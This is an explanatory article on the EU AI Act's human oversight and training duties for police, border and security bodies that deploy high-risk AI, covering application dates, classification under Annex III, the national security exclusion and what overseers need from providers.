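# Human oversight training under the EU AI Act: what deployers of high-risk AI must do and what is left to member states

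## The law, its dates and who it addresses

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI and attaches conditions to others, which it classes as high-risk. One condition is human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand the system, monitor it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations include police forces, border guards and immigration offices.

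The duty to train these people is in Article 26(2), but the Act sets no syllabus, minimum hours, examination or certificate. The duty does not yet bind any police force. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start date for most police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A separate rule for older systems gives many forces until 2 August 2030 to comply.

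### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. Article 5 bans the nine practices at the highest level, "unacceptable". Several concern policing, such as predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Article 5 also bans live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions. High-risk systems come next. Below them, limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and the remaining systems pose minimal or no risk. Article 4, on AI literacy (the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way), applies to every organisation that provides AI or uses it professionally, whatever the level of risk.

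Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law and applies to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses, and is how police and border systems typically qualify. Since the list is based on use, not technology alone, face-matching software is high-risk when it picks a burglary suspect out of CCTV footage but not when it unlocks a phone.

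### Provider, deployer and overseer

Article 3 defines providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, reproduces the definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions expressly include public authorities.

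Usually the vendor is the provider and the police force is the deployer. But "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a force whose analysts build a risk-scoring tool and run it under the force's name is both provider and deployer, with the duties of each.

Police readers may misread the word "operator", which in a control room means the person at the screen. In the Act it means any organisation or person in the supply chain, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Here, *overseer* means the person at the screen if the deployer has assigned them oversight of the system, though the Act does not define that term. Article 26(2) is addressed to deployers, so if an untrained officer accepts a false match, it is the force that has breached the training duty.

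### The police, border and biometric uses in Annex III

Three of the eight areas in Annex III concern police and border work most directly: biometrics (point 1), law enforcement (point 6) and migration, asylum and border control (point 7). The table condenses the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The examples come from three pages by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help desk for the Act: *Biometrics*, *Law Enforcement* and *Migration, asylum and border control management*. They are illustrations and not part of the law.

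| Point | Use | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Remote biometric identification: identifying people without their active involvement | Software compares a CCTV image of a burglar with a database of faces |
| 1(b) | Sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data | Airport cameras group passengers by inferred ethnic origin |
| 1(c) | Emotion recognition | A body-worn camera flags an "aggressive posture" |
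| 6(a) | Assessing the risk that someone becomes a victim of crime | A tool rates the danger to a person who has reported domestic violence |
| 6(b) | Polygraphs and similar tools | Software reads facial micro-expressions during an interrogation |
| 6(c) | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Forensic software checks whether a phone video is a deepfake |
| 6(d) | Assessing the risk of offending or reoffending (not from profiling alone), personality traits or past criminal behaviour | A score estimates whether a young detainee will reoffend |
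| 6(e) | Profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime | A monitoring tool flags social media users for possible extremist ties |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools | A border guard sees a credibility indicator while interviewing a traveller |
| 7(b) | Assessing a security, health or irregular-migration risk | A traveller's risk score helps a guard decide on a second check |
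| 7(c) | Helping to examine asylum, visa or residence applications | Speech analysis suggests an asylum seeker's region of origin |
| 7(d) | Detecting, recognising or identifying people in border management, except when verifying travel documents | A surveillance tower detects people near the border and alerts a patrol |

All three points cover these uses only to the extent that EU or national law allows them. Being on the list therefore doesn't authorise a use, and a force that wants to run an emotion-reading camera still has to find its legal basis elsewhere.

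Point 6 also covers more than police forces. The Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, and the Commission's examples for point 6(d) include tools for prisons and probation officers. Police forces may also use high-risk systems listed elsewhere in the annex, such as software that sets priorities for dispatching patrols to emergency calls (point 5(d)) or filters job applications (point 4(a)).

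According to the AI Act Service Desk, point 6 of Annex III does not cover police tools such as number-plate readers, gunshot detectors and burglary maps that name no individual. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the entire Act.

### What applies now and what comes later

The 2026 amendment changed some dates, but the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to everything without a date of its own. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reprints the consolidated articles, including this date.

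| Date | What starts to apply | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy (reworded from 27 July 2026); the eight older bans in Article 5 | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities and penalties | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | General date, including most transparency duties | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban: AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Applies |
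| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III systems | Still to come |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products | Still to come |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Still to come |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance deadline for older AI components of the EU's large IT systems | Still to come |

Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, including oversight training. The legislators postponed both articles and the classification rule in Article 6. A force that uses a listed system in December 2026 therefore has no duty under the Act to train an overseer for that system, but Article 4 still requires it to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy.

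### Systems already in use

A force that looks only at 2 December 2027 may get its own deadline wrong, because Article 111 treats older systems differently. The *Article 111* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could in principle run an unchanged old system indefinitely without coming under Article 26.

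This exemption does not cover systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Whether a system is intended for public authorities depends on the provider, since Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation.

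The cut-off between old and new takes a little work to find. Before the amendment it was 2 August 2026. The new wording refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and Article 113 gives different parts of that chapter different dates. Recital 39 of the amendment points to the moment when the relevant high-risk provisions apply, which for an Annex III system is 2 December 2027. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs in front of a law's articles. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.)

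Under the same recital, the date of the first unit of a "type and model" applies to all later ones. If a vendor sold one copy of a system before the cut-off, a force can buy another copy in 2029 and still treat it as an old system, provided the design is the same. The words "type and model" do not appear in Article 111 itself, so a cautious buyer would not rely too heavily on them. The recital does not change the 2030 deadline for public authorities.

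Suppose a city police force bought a face-matching tool in October 2026 and began using it the next month, and that the vendor never changes its design. Detectives feed in a CCTV still, and the tool returns possible matches from the force's custody photographs. This is remote biometric identification after the event, so it falls under point 1(a).

Article 26 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, but not to the force's tool, which was already in service. The force's deadline is 2 August 2030, almost four years after the purchase. By then it should have assigned oversight of the tool to people who have finished their training. A neighbouring force that buys a newly released product in January 2028 needs trained overseers from the first day of use.

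The example assumes that the system never changes. If the vendor redesigns the matching software in March 2028 and the change is significant, the Act applies from then on, and the training duty starts more than two years early. Article 111 gives no test for significance. The nearest term defined in Article 3 is "substantial modification", a change that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A force with an old system would benefit from a contract that requires the vendor to announce design changes in advance.

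AI components of the EU's own large IT systems for borders, policing and justice must comply by 31 December 2030 if they are on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. These systems include the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System, the asylum database Eurodac, the Entry/Exit System and the travel authorisation system ETIAS. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists the laws that established them. The legislators kept the 2027 cut-off when they moved the others. On the wording of Article 111, a component that enters service in October 2027 therefore falls under the ordinary rule for public authorities and must comply by 2 August 2030, about five months earlier than a component installed the previous spring.

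The two deadlines are easy to confuse. An FAQ from the AI Act Service Desk gives 31 December 2030 for older public-authority systems in general, but Article 111(2) sets 2 August 2030, and the amendment did not change that date. A force should plan by the date in the article.

### Why the legislators moved the dates

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Observers expected a deal with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over Annex I, the list of product safety laws, delayed it. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the footnotes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's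 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

The European Parliament and Council give their reasons in recitals 2 and 40. The technical standards that providers were to rely on were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have been used instead. Member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected, and the legislators judged that keeping to 2 August 2026 risked significantly higher costs.

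These reasons for the delay mostly concern providers and regulators. A vendor can fairly object that it cannot build to an unpublished standard, but a police force can start teaching officers how face matching goes wrong without a harmonised standard. To train them properly on a particular system, it needs the vendor's instructions for use, which late standards may delay. The recitals on the delay give no separate reason for postponing the training of overseers.

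The extra time also does not clarify what the duty requires. From December 2027 a force that deploys a new high-risk system must have trained overseers. The force will presumably choose the course, but much of it will depend on the provider's instructions for use. Under the amended Article 96, the Commission is to issue guidelines on subjects that include Article 26. National parliaments may want a say, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act, may review the result afterwards. This raises the question of who decides what training is enough.

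## Deciding whether a police or security system is covered

The training duty in Article 26(2) applies only to high-risk systems, so a police force has to know how its tools are classified before it appoints anyone to oversee them. It needs to check whether each tool is an AI system, whether Annex III lists its purpose, and whether the provider can claim an exception for minor tasks, which is not available if the tool profiles people. A body that also does security work must check whether it uses the tool exclusively for national security.

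The fullest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the 2 February deadline. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But inspectors will probably start from them, as the compliance software company Secure Privacy points out, and a provider that classifies a system differently should have its reasons on file.

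The European Commission does not seem to have published a final version of the guidelines by early December 2026. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that comments were due by 23 June and that the date of the final text was unclear. Secure Privacy later reported that the consultation had been extended to 23 July and that adoption was promised by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, mentions no formal timetable. A police force that relies on the draft should record this and check again when the final text is published.

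### AI systems with a listed purpose

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A database query that returns every record with a given number plate does not infer, because it only follows rules a programmer wrote. Face-matching software falls within the definition because it has learned from examples how to tell faces apart.

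The next step is to check the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. The provider also classifies the system, under the supervision of the market surveillance authority. If the provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote it.

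A police force can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. For example, if a force sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rate the credibility of witnesses, it is using the chatbot to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which is a listed high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1), the force may then take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

Point 6 of Annex III, on law enforcement, covers only systems intended for use by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, or by EU bodies supporting them. The European Commission decides whether a body is a law enforcement authority by its function, not its name. A customs service counts when it investigates smuggling but not when it checks tariffs. An accounting firm that screens for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations is not acting for the police. Point 1(a), on remote biometric identification, isn't limited by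 who uses the system, so a facial recognition search can be high-risk whoever runs it.

Point 1(a) covers a face search only if the person being identified takes no active part in it. In the Commission's examples, comparing a burglar's CCTV image with police records is remote identification, but comparing a photograph taken in custody is not, because the suspect takes part in the procedure. If the vendor intends its product for both uses, the product is high-risk.

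The draft is less clear on searches that link crimes. In one passage, the Commission says that using biometric samples to link cases is not identification. In another, it calls it "initial identification" when police compare a burglar's face with biometric traces from other crime scenes to see whether the same person was involved. Perhaps the second search is also meant to reveal who the burglar is, but the Commission does not say so. Until it clarifies this, a police force would be wise to treat such a tool as high-risk.

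For link analysis without biometrics, the test is whether the tool assesses incidents or people. According to the AI Act Service Desk, point 6(e) covers a system that uses witness descriptions to single out potential suspects, but not one that reads crime reports and groups incidents into a possible series, even if the reports describe suspects. *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, an overview by the law firm Timelex, lists assessing a suspect's flight risk and their importance in a criminal network as likely examples of profiling under this point. Software that ranks the members of a drug gang would therefore be high-risk.

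### The exception for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it does only one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect decision-making patterns or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
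- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers.

According to the AI Act Service Desk, the exception can cover software that spots mismatched dates in a probation officer's risk assessment form, and software that gathers and pre-sorts convictions and probation reports for a case file. But the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly. Sorting documents into fixed folders is a procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is a judgement that may sway the decision. A recommendation on a particular case also goes beyond preparation.

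A vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If an indexing module feeds a module that scores suspects, the Commission assesses the two together. It takes the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked actions.

Only the provider can claim the exception. It must document its reasons before it markets the system or puts it into service, and it must register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database when they buy, but police can't see law enforcement registrations, which Article 49(4) puts in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. A police force will have to ask the provider for its written assessment. If the claim is sound, Article 26 does not apply and so does not require oversight training, though the general duty on AI literacy remains.

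A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its purpose is listed, however minor its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. A tool that estimates the danger to someone who has reported domestic violence does this, so its provider cannot claim the exception for minor tasks. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, and neither is assessing a district's terrorism threat level if the assessment evaluates no individual.

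Face search is less clear-cut, but on the Commission's reading the exception probably does not cover it, because a ranked list of possible suspects is specific to the case and may lead directly to an arrest. The doubt arises because putting a name to a face does not necessarily evaluate the person, and a vendor might point out that recital 53 of the Act lists searching among preparatory tasks.

### A human check does not change the class

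According to the Commission, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class merely by requiring an officer to review every result. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review does not change. The nature of the human role can still help to show that the system's own task is minor.

A rule that human oversight takes a system out of the high-risk class would defeat itself. The Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so the rule would also remove the duty to train the overseer. The Commission's draft is not entirely consistent on this point. The Commission exempts a tool that helps position firefighters before a wildfire, and mentions in its reasons that analysts and a commander will confirm the priorities. A vendor could try to use that example to argue that human review is enough for an exemption. The better reading is that the tool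 is exempt because it only prepares for a later decision.

### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes an AI system from the Act to the extent that someone markets it, puts it into service or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The type of body makes no difference. The exclusion can therefore cover a police unit that uses a system purely for national security, while an intelligence service that helps to investigate a crime can be subject to the Act.

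Recital 24 explains what happens when purposes mix:

- If a body uses a national security system for policing or public security, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The body must then make sure that the system complies.
- If a provider markets a system for both national security and policing, the provider must comply with the Act. Bodies that use the system for national security remain free of it for that use.
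- If a body takes a system sold for policing and uses it only for national security, the Act does not apply to that use.

The Commission takes the same view. It would classify a system intended for both police and intelligence services as high-risk but would not place a deployer's duties on the intelligence services. Whether a particular user needs trained overseers therefore depends on what that user does with the system, even if the vendor describes it as "high-risk".

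The Act does not define national security. The Court of Justice considered the term in two judgments of 6 October 2020, both about communications data. *Privacy International* concerned a United Kingdom requirement for telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk to its security and intelligence agencies. The Court held that states may define their essential security interests, but that EU law does not cease to apply merely because a measure is meant to protect national security. It rejected governments' argument that EU law did not apply because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

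In *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian rules, the Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. The Court distinguished such threats from the general risk of disturbances to public security, even serious ones. On that reasoning, a police force could not exclude a system used at an ordinary demonstration from the Act just by calling the demonstration a national security matter.

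These judgments do not apply straightforwardly to the AI Act. They concerned duties that states had imposed on private companies, which the Court distinguished from measures that states carry out themselves. Article 2(3) also excludes national security uses whatever type of body is involved, which makes it harder to argue that the Act still applies because a company runs the system. The judgments are more useful for deciding whether a purpose really is national security.

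### One face-search tool in four hands

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor releases a face-search tool that compares CCTV images with a database of known people. The vendor sells it to both police and intelligence services. The tool is high-risk because policing is one of its intended purposes, but the training duty depends on what the deployer uses it for.

| User | Purpose of the search | Trained overseer required by Article 26(2)? |
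|---|---|---|
| Criminal police | Identify a burglar | Yes |
| Intelligence service | Assess a foreign threat, with no law enforcement purpose | No |
| Intelligence service | Identify a murder suspect for detectives | Yes, for that use |
| Garda Síochána | Identify a burglar | Yes |
| Garda Síochána | Protect state security, with no law enforcement purpose | No |
| Joint counter-terrorism centre | Find a suspect for arrest | Yes |
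| Joint counter-terrorism centre | Produce intelligence only, with no law enforcement purpose | No |

The criminal police are clearly covered. An identification tool they use remains high-risk, and its overseer still needs training, even if a first identification needs no prior authorisation from a judge or other authority.

An intelligence service has no such duty while it works exclusively on national security. It does have the duty if it runs a search to help detectives solve a murder, because that search serves law enforcement. Neither recital 24 nor the Commission's passage on intelligence services covers a service that finds a match for its own purposes and later passes the name to the police. Under the wording of Article 2(3), the original search probably stays outside the Act. If detectives then run the face through their own tool, they need a trained overseer for that search.

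Ireland's Garda Síochána is both the national police and the country's domestic security service, so it would have to separate the two kinds of work to decide whether a system is covered. This is difficult because espionage and terrorism are crimes as well as threats to the state, and a search that begins as security work may turn into a search for evidence against a suspect. If the same officers use the tool for both, it makes sense to train them all. A separate installation with its own staff could stay outside the Act, but only while nobody uses it for criminal cases.

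In a joint police and intelligence centre, the first step is to identify the deployer, which may be the centre itself or the agencies that send staff to it. The Commission would classify a jointly developed system as high-risk if the partners also intend it for law enforcement. The duty therefore still applies to police officers who work alongside intelligence officers in the centre. The partners would benefit from agreeing in writing who assigns the overseers and recording the purpose of each search, so that an inspector can later tell police work from intelligence work.

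### Is the exclusion too broad?

Critics think authorities can too easily present policing as national security. In *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan warns that authorities could put a protest under AI surveillance and cite national security to avoid the Act's rules for police. The group accepts that the Treaty reserves national security to the member states but denies that this requires excluding it from the Act completely. It argues that states must still respect general principles of EU law such as proportionality, which requires a measure to be necessary and suited to its aim.

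The protest example is legally weaker than it looks, because Article 2(3) exempts a system on national security grounds only if that is its exclusive purpose, and public security uses are covered under recital 24. The practical concern is more serious. The authority that wants to use the system is the first to judge its own purpose, and if it decides that the Act does not apply, it may never tell the inspector who could disagree.

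*Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing and borders, adds that the scope of the exclusion appears to clash with the Court's case law and predicts litigation. It also describes how a group of senior police officers and EU governments, with France in a key role, lobbied to weaken the Act. According to an internal document that Statewatch obtained, the police group brought about changes to the rules on classification and biometrics, among others. The passage on lobbying does not mention the national security exclusion, so it is better evidence of police influence on the Act as a whole than of how Article 2(3) came about.

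The states' case rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty, under which the EU must respect essential state functions and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The argument has force because the AI Act relies on documents from providers and on outside inspectors, and a state may reasonably hesitate to reveal an intelligence service's methods to either. Excluded services must still follow other rules, including national law and human rights obligations.

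But Article 4(2) TEU does not fully explain why the exclusion has to be this wide. It also lists "maintaining law and order" among the essential state functions, yet the Act regulates police systems. The states therefore have to rely on the sentence that makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Under *Privacy International*, that sentence does not put every national security measure beyond EU law. The Court has not yet said how far that reasoning limits Article 2(3) of the Act.

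In the meantime, member states can clarify for themselves which police and security uses the Act covers. Danes je nov dan wants Slovenia to adopt a strict protocol that defines national security uses narrowly and separates them from criminal investigations. Such a protocol would also help a body like the Garda decide which officers need oversight training before they use a shared tool.

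## Appointing overseers and getting what they need from the provider

Once a force knows that a tool is high-risk, it must choose people to oversee it. Whether they can do the job depends on both the provider and the force, and lawyers disagree about how responsibility is divided between the two.

Suppose a police control room uses a tool that rates, from 1 to 10, the danger to people who report domestic violence. An officer sees the score while the caller is still on the line and decides how quickly to send a patrol. The tool is high-risk, and its vendor is the provider.

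### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page).

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. The control room officer might need to know that the tool uses only recorded incidents, so a woman who has never called before can get a low score however dangerous her partner is. The officer should also notice if every call since midnight has scored 2, because that suggests a broken data feed.

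Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system informs a decision that a person takes. An officer who has seen forty sensible scores in one shift will be tempted to accept the forty-first without listening closely to the caller. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias.

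Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A score of 7 might mean a 70% chance of further violence, a higher score than 70% of past cases, or just a label the vendor chose. These are very different things to tell a patrol, and the officer cannot work out which is right from the number alone.

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If a caller has a score of 2 but the officer hears someone breaking down a door in the background, the software must let the officer send a car at once. A tool that automatically moves such calls to the bottom of the queue, with no way to move them back, does not meet this requirement.

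Point (e) covers intervening in the system or stopping it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. In a control room, a safe state presumably means that calls still come through and officers grade them by hand. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that such controls always work, because a stop switch helps only if someone can foresee what should trigger it, and because some actions cannot be undone. They are writing about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but simple scoring tools have a similar limit, since switching one off does not help a caller it has already rated wrongly.

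### What the provider builds in and what it leaves to the force

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor of the control room tool could build in a screen that hides the score until the officer has entered an assessment. It could also identify a measure for the force to carry out, such as having a sergeant review low scores when the caller mentions a weapon. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before it markets the system or puts it into service, so a force should not have to design its oversight arrangements from scratch. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires a check by two people, with exceptions.

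The force learns about these measures from the instructions for use. Recital 72, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, mentions both the oversight measures and help with interpreting the output. Article 13 sets out what the instructions must contain. The table takes the items that matter most for training from the European Commission's *Article 13* page and applies them to the control room.

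| Article 13(3) | What the instructions must contain | What the officer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, how the provider measures it, and known circumstances that may affect it | How often the tool gives a low score to someone who is later attacked |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Whether the score is less safe to use when a caller speaks through an interpreter |
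| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups, "when appropriate" | Whether the tool misses more danger to older victims |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | What a 7 means |
| (d) | The human oversight measures | Which scores need a second look, and by whom |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs, "where relevant" | How to find past scores and check them against what happened |

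A vendor that gives no accuracy figures for older victims can argue that they were not appropriate, but it must always provide the overall accuracy and the oversight measures.

The provider's instructions must be clear and comprehensible to deployers, but an officer handling a call needs them to be clearer than a procurement department does. Someone at the force will probably have to turn an error rate into advice that the officer can use during the call.

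The provider may also have to offer training. Article 9 requires it to manage the system's risks, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page says this includes safer design, controls on the risks that remain, the information required by Article 13 and, "where appropriate", training for deployers. The Act does not define when training is appropriate. If a tool is safe only when officers interpret its scores well, the provider would find it hard to justify offering no training. For a simpler tool, a good manual might be enough. Since the training is for "deployers", a provider could probably teach a force's instructors and leave them to teach everyone else. A force that wants more training than this should require it in the purchase contract.

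Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect deployers to have, and the likely context of use. Before it buys, a force can therefore ask which users and working conditions the provider had in mind. The provider may have designed the tool for analysts who study each case for ten minutes, while the force plans to give it to call handlers who have one minute. The force would then need a different tool or much more training.

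### When a force becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists two more ways a force can become a provider, besides building its own system or giving ordinary software a high-risk purpose, as with the chatbot that rates witnesses. A force takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, although a contract can allocate those duties differently. It also takes them on if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.

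If the control room's technical staff retrain the tool on the force's own case files, that could be a substantial modification, unless the vendor foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment. Under Article 13(3)(c), the instructions for use must describe any changes the vendor planned at that stage, so the staff can check before they start. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the think tank CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

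A force that becomes the provider must itself make the five abilities possible and write the instructions its overseers will follow. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must still help. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Anyone designing a training course would want the list of failure modes.

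But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily say so in its terms of use. If a police force uses the chatbot to rate witnesses anyway, it may have to find out for itself how the chatbot fails before it can teach officers to spot the failures.

### Choosing the overseers

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page refers to "natural persons", so a force cannot assign the job to other software or to the control room as a unit. The paragraph does not mention a written record, but a force that cannot name the overseer on a given night will struggle to show that it assigned anyone.

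It is less obvious whether the overseer should be the officer who reads the scores or a supervisor who watches how everyone in the room uses them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare two kinds of human involvement to a gate and a switch. The officer is a gate if no patrol can leave until they confirm the priority, while a supervisor is a switch if the process continues unless they step in. Baum and Laux classify human oversight in the legal sense as a switch, and add that the overseer must be prepared and able to intervene effectively.

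However, they do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms, and Article 14(4)(d) fits the officer at least as well, because the person who reads a score is the one who can disregard it. It is safer to treat both as overseers and train them for different tasks. If one person has to do both jobs, the force should have someone else review a sample of the decisions, because people are bad at catching mistakes they have just made.

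Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, groups the requirements of Article 14 under three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment in which they work. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises her chapter, which appeared in a commentary on the Act in May 2026. She developed the markers for the provider's article, but they also suit the deployer's article, where competence and training contribute to comprehension, authority is itself a marker, and support falls largely under environment.

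*Competence* is what a person can do, regardless of the courses they have attended. Under Recital 91, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" and must be sufficient for the overseer's tasks. A control room officer who has a training certificate but lacks this competence might take a score of 2 as proof that the caller is safe, when it means only that the tool found little on file.

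*Training* prepares a person for the particular job and system. A detective who has investigated domestic violence for twenty years knows the subject better than the vendor. But if she covers a night shift having never seen the tool, she may not know that it treats an unanswered question as a "no", and so trust scores based on half-completed forms.

An officer lacks *authority* if they believe a score is wrong but cannot raise the call's priority without an inspector who is off duty. Authority can also be merely formal, because officers will soon stop overriding scores if managers question every override and never an acceptance. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU guidelines on the General Data Protection Regulation similarly treat human involvement as meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the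 decision. Those guidelines do not determine what Article 26(2) means, and police data processing mostly comes under a separate directive, but the reasoning is easy to apply here.

*Support* appears in Article 26(2) but not in recital 91's list of qualities. It presumably includes time, staffing, technical help and access to other information about the case. An officer with three callers waiting and thirty seconds for each score lacks this support, however good the training was. Fink writes that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without the understanding or time to influence them, which she calls setting the human up for failure.

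Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar reading of Article 26(2) through a different argument. They take it to require that overseers have both access to the relevant knowledge and the power to change what happens. A force that spends its whole budget on courses would give overseers only the knowledge.

Fink also doubts that people are good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output. They are better at giving the affected person a hearing. This should influence what a force asks its overseers to do. The control room officer cannot recalculate the score, but can ask whether the man outside has a knife, which may not be in the tool's data. Levitina would go further and have organisations set criteria for the competence, knowledge and even moral character of the people who review automated decisions. She thinks the Act does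 too little about their quality. The next section considers whether Article 26(2) sets any minimum.

### Must a force carry out the provider's measures?

Suppose the vendor's instructions require a sergeant to review every score below 4 when the caller mentions a weapon. The force appoints trained officers but never sets up the review.

Gardhouse and colleagues would not consider this a breach, because they think providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not implement them. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but argue that this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They also find no such duty in Article 26(5), on monitoring, which they think requires only passive observation and suspending the system when risks arise. That leaves appointing competent people as the deployer's only explicit oversight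 duty.

The Act's wording supports the opposite view. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. Under Article 13(3)(d), those instructions must contain the oversight measures referred to in Article 14, including those the provider leaves to the deployer. A force that skips the sergeant's review is therefore not following the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 13(1), the general transparency rule, for their narrower reading of the instructions and do not address Article 13(3)(d) at that point.

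Article 26(3) also suggests that a force must implement the provider's oversight measures. It protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It would be strange to protect a force's freedom to decide how to implement the measures if it could ignore them.

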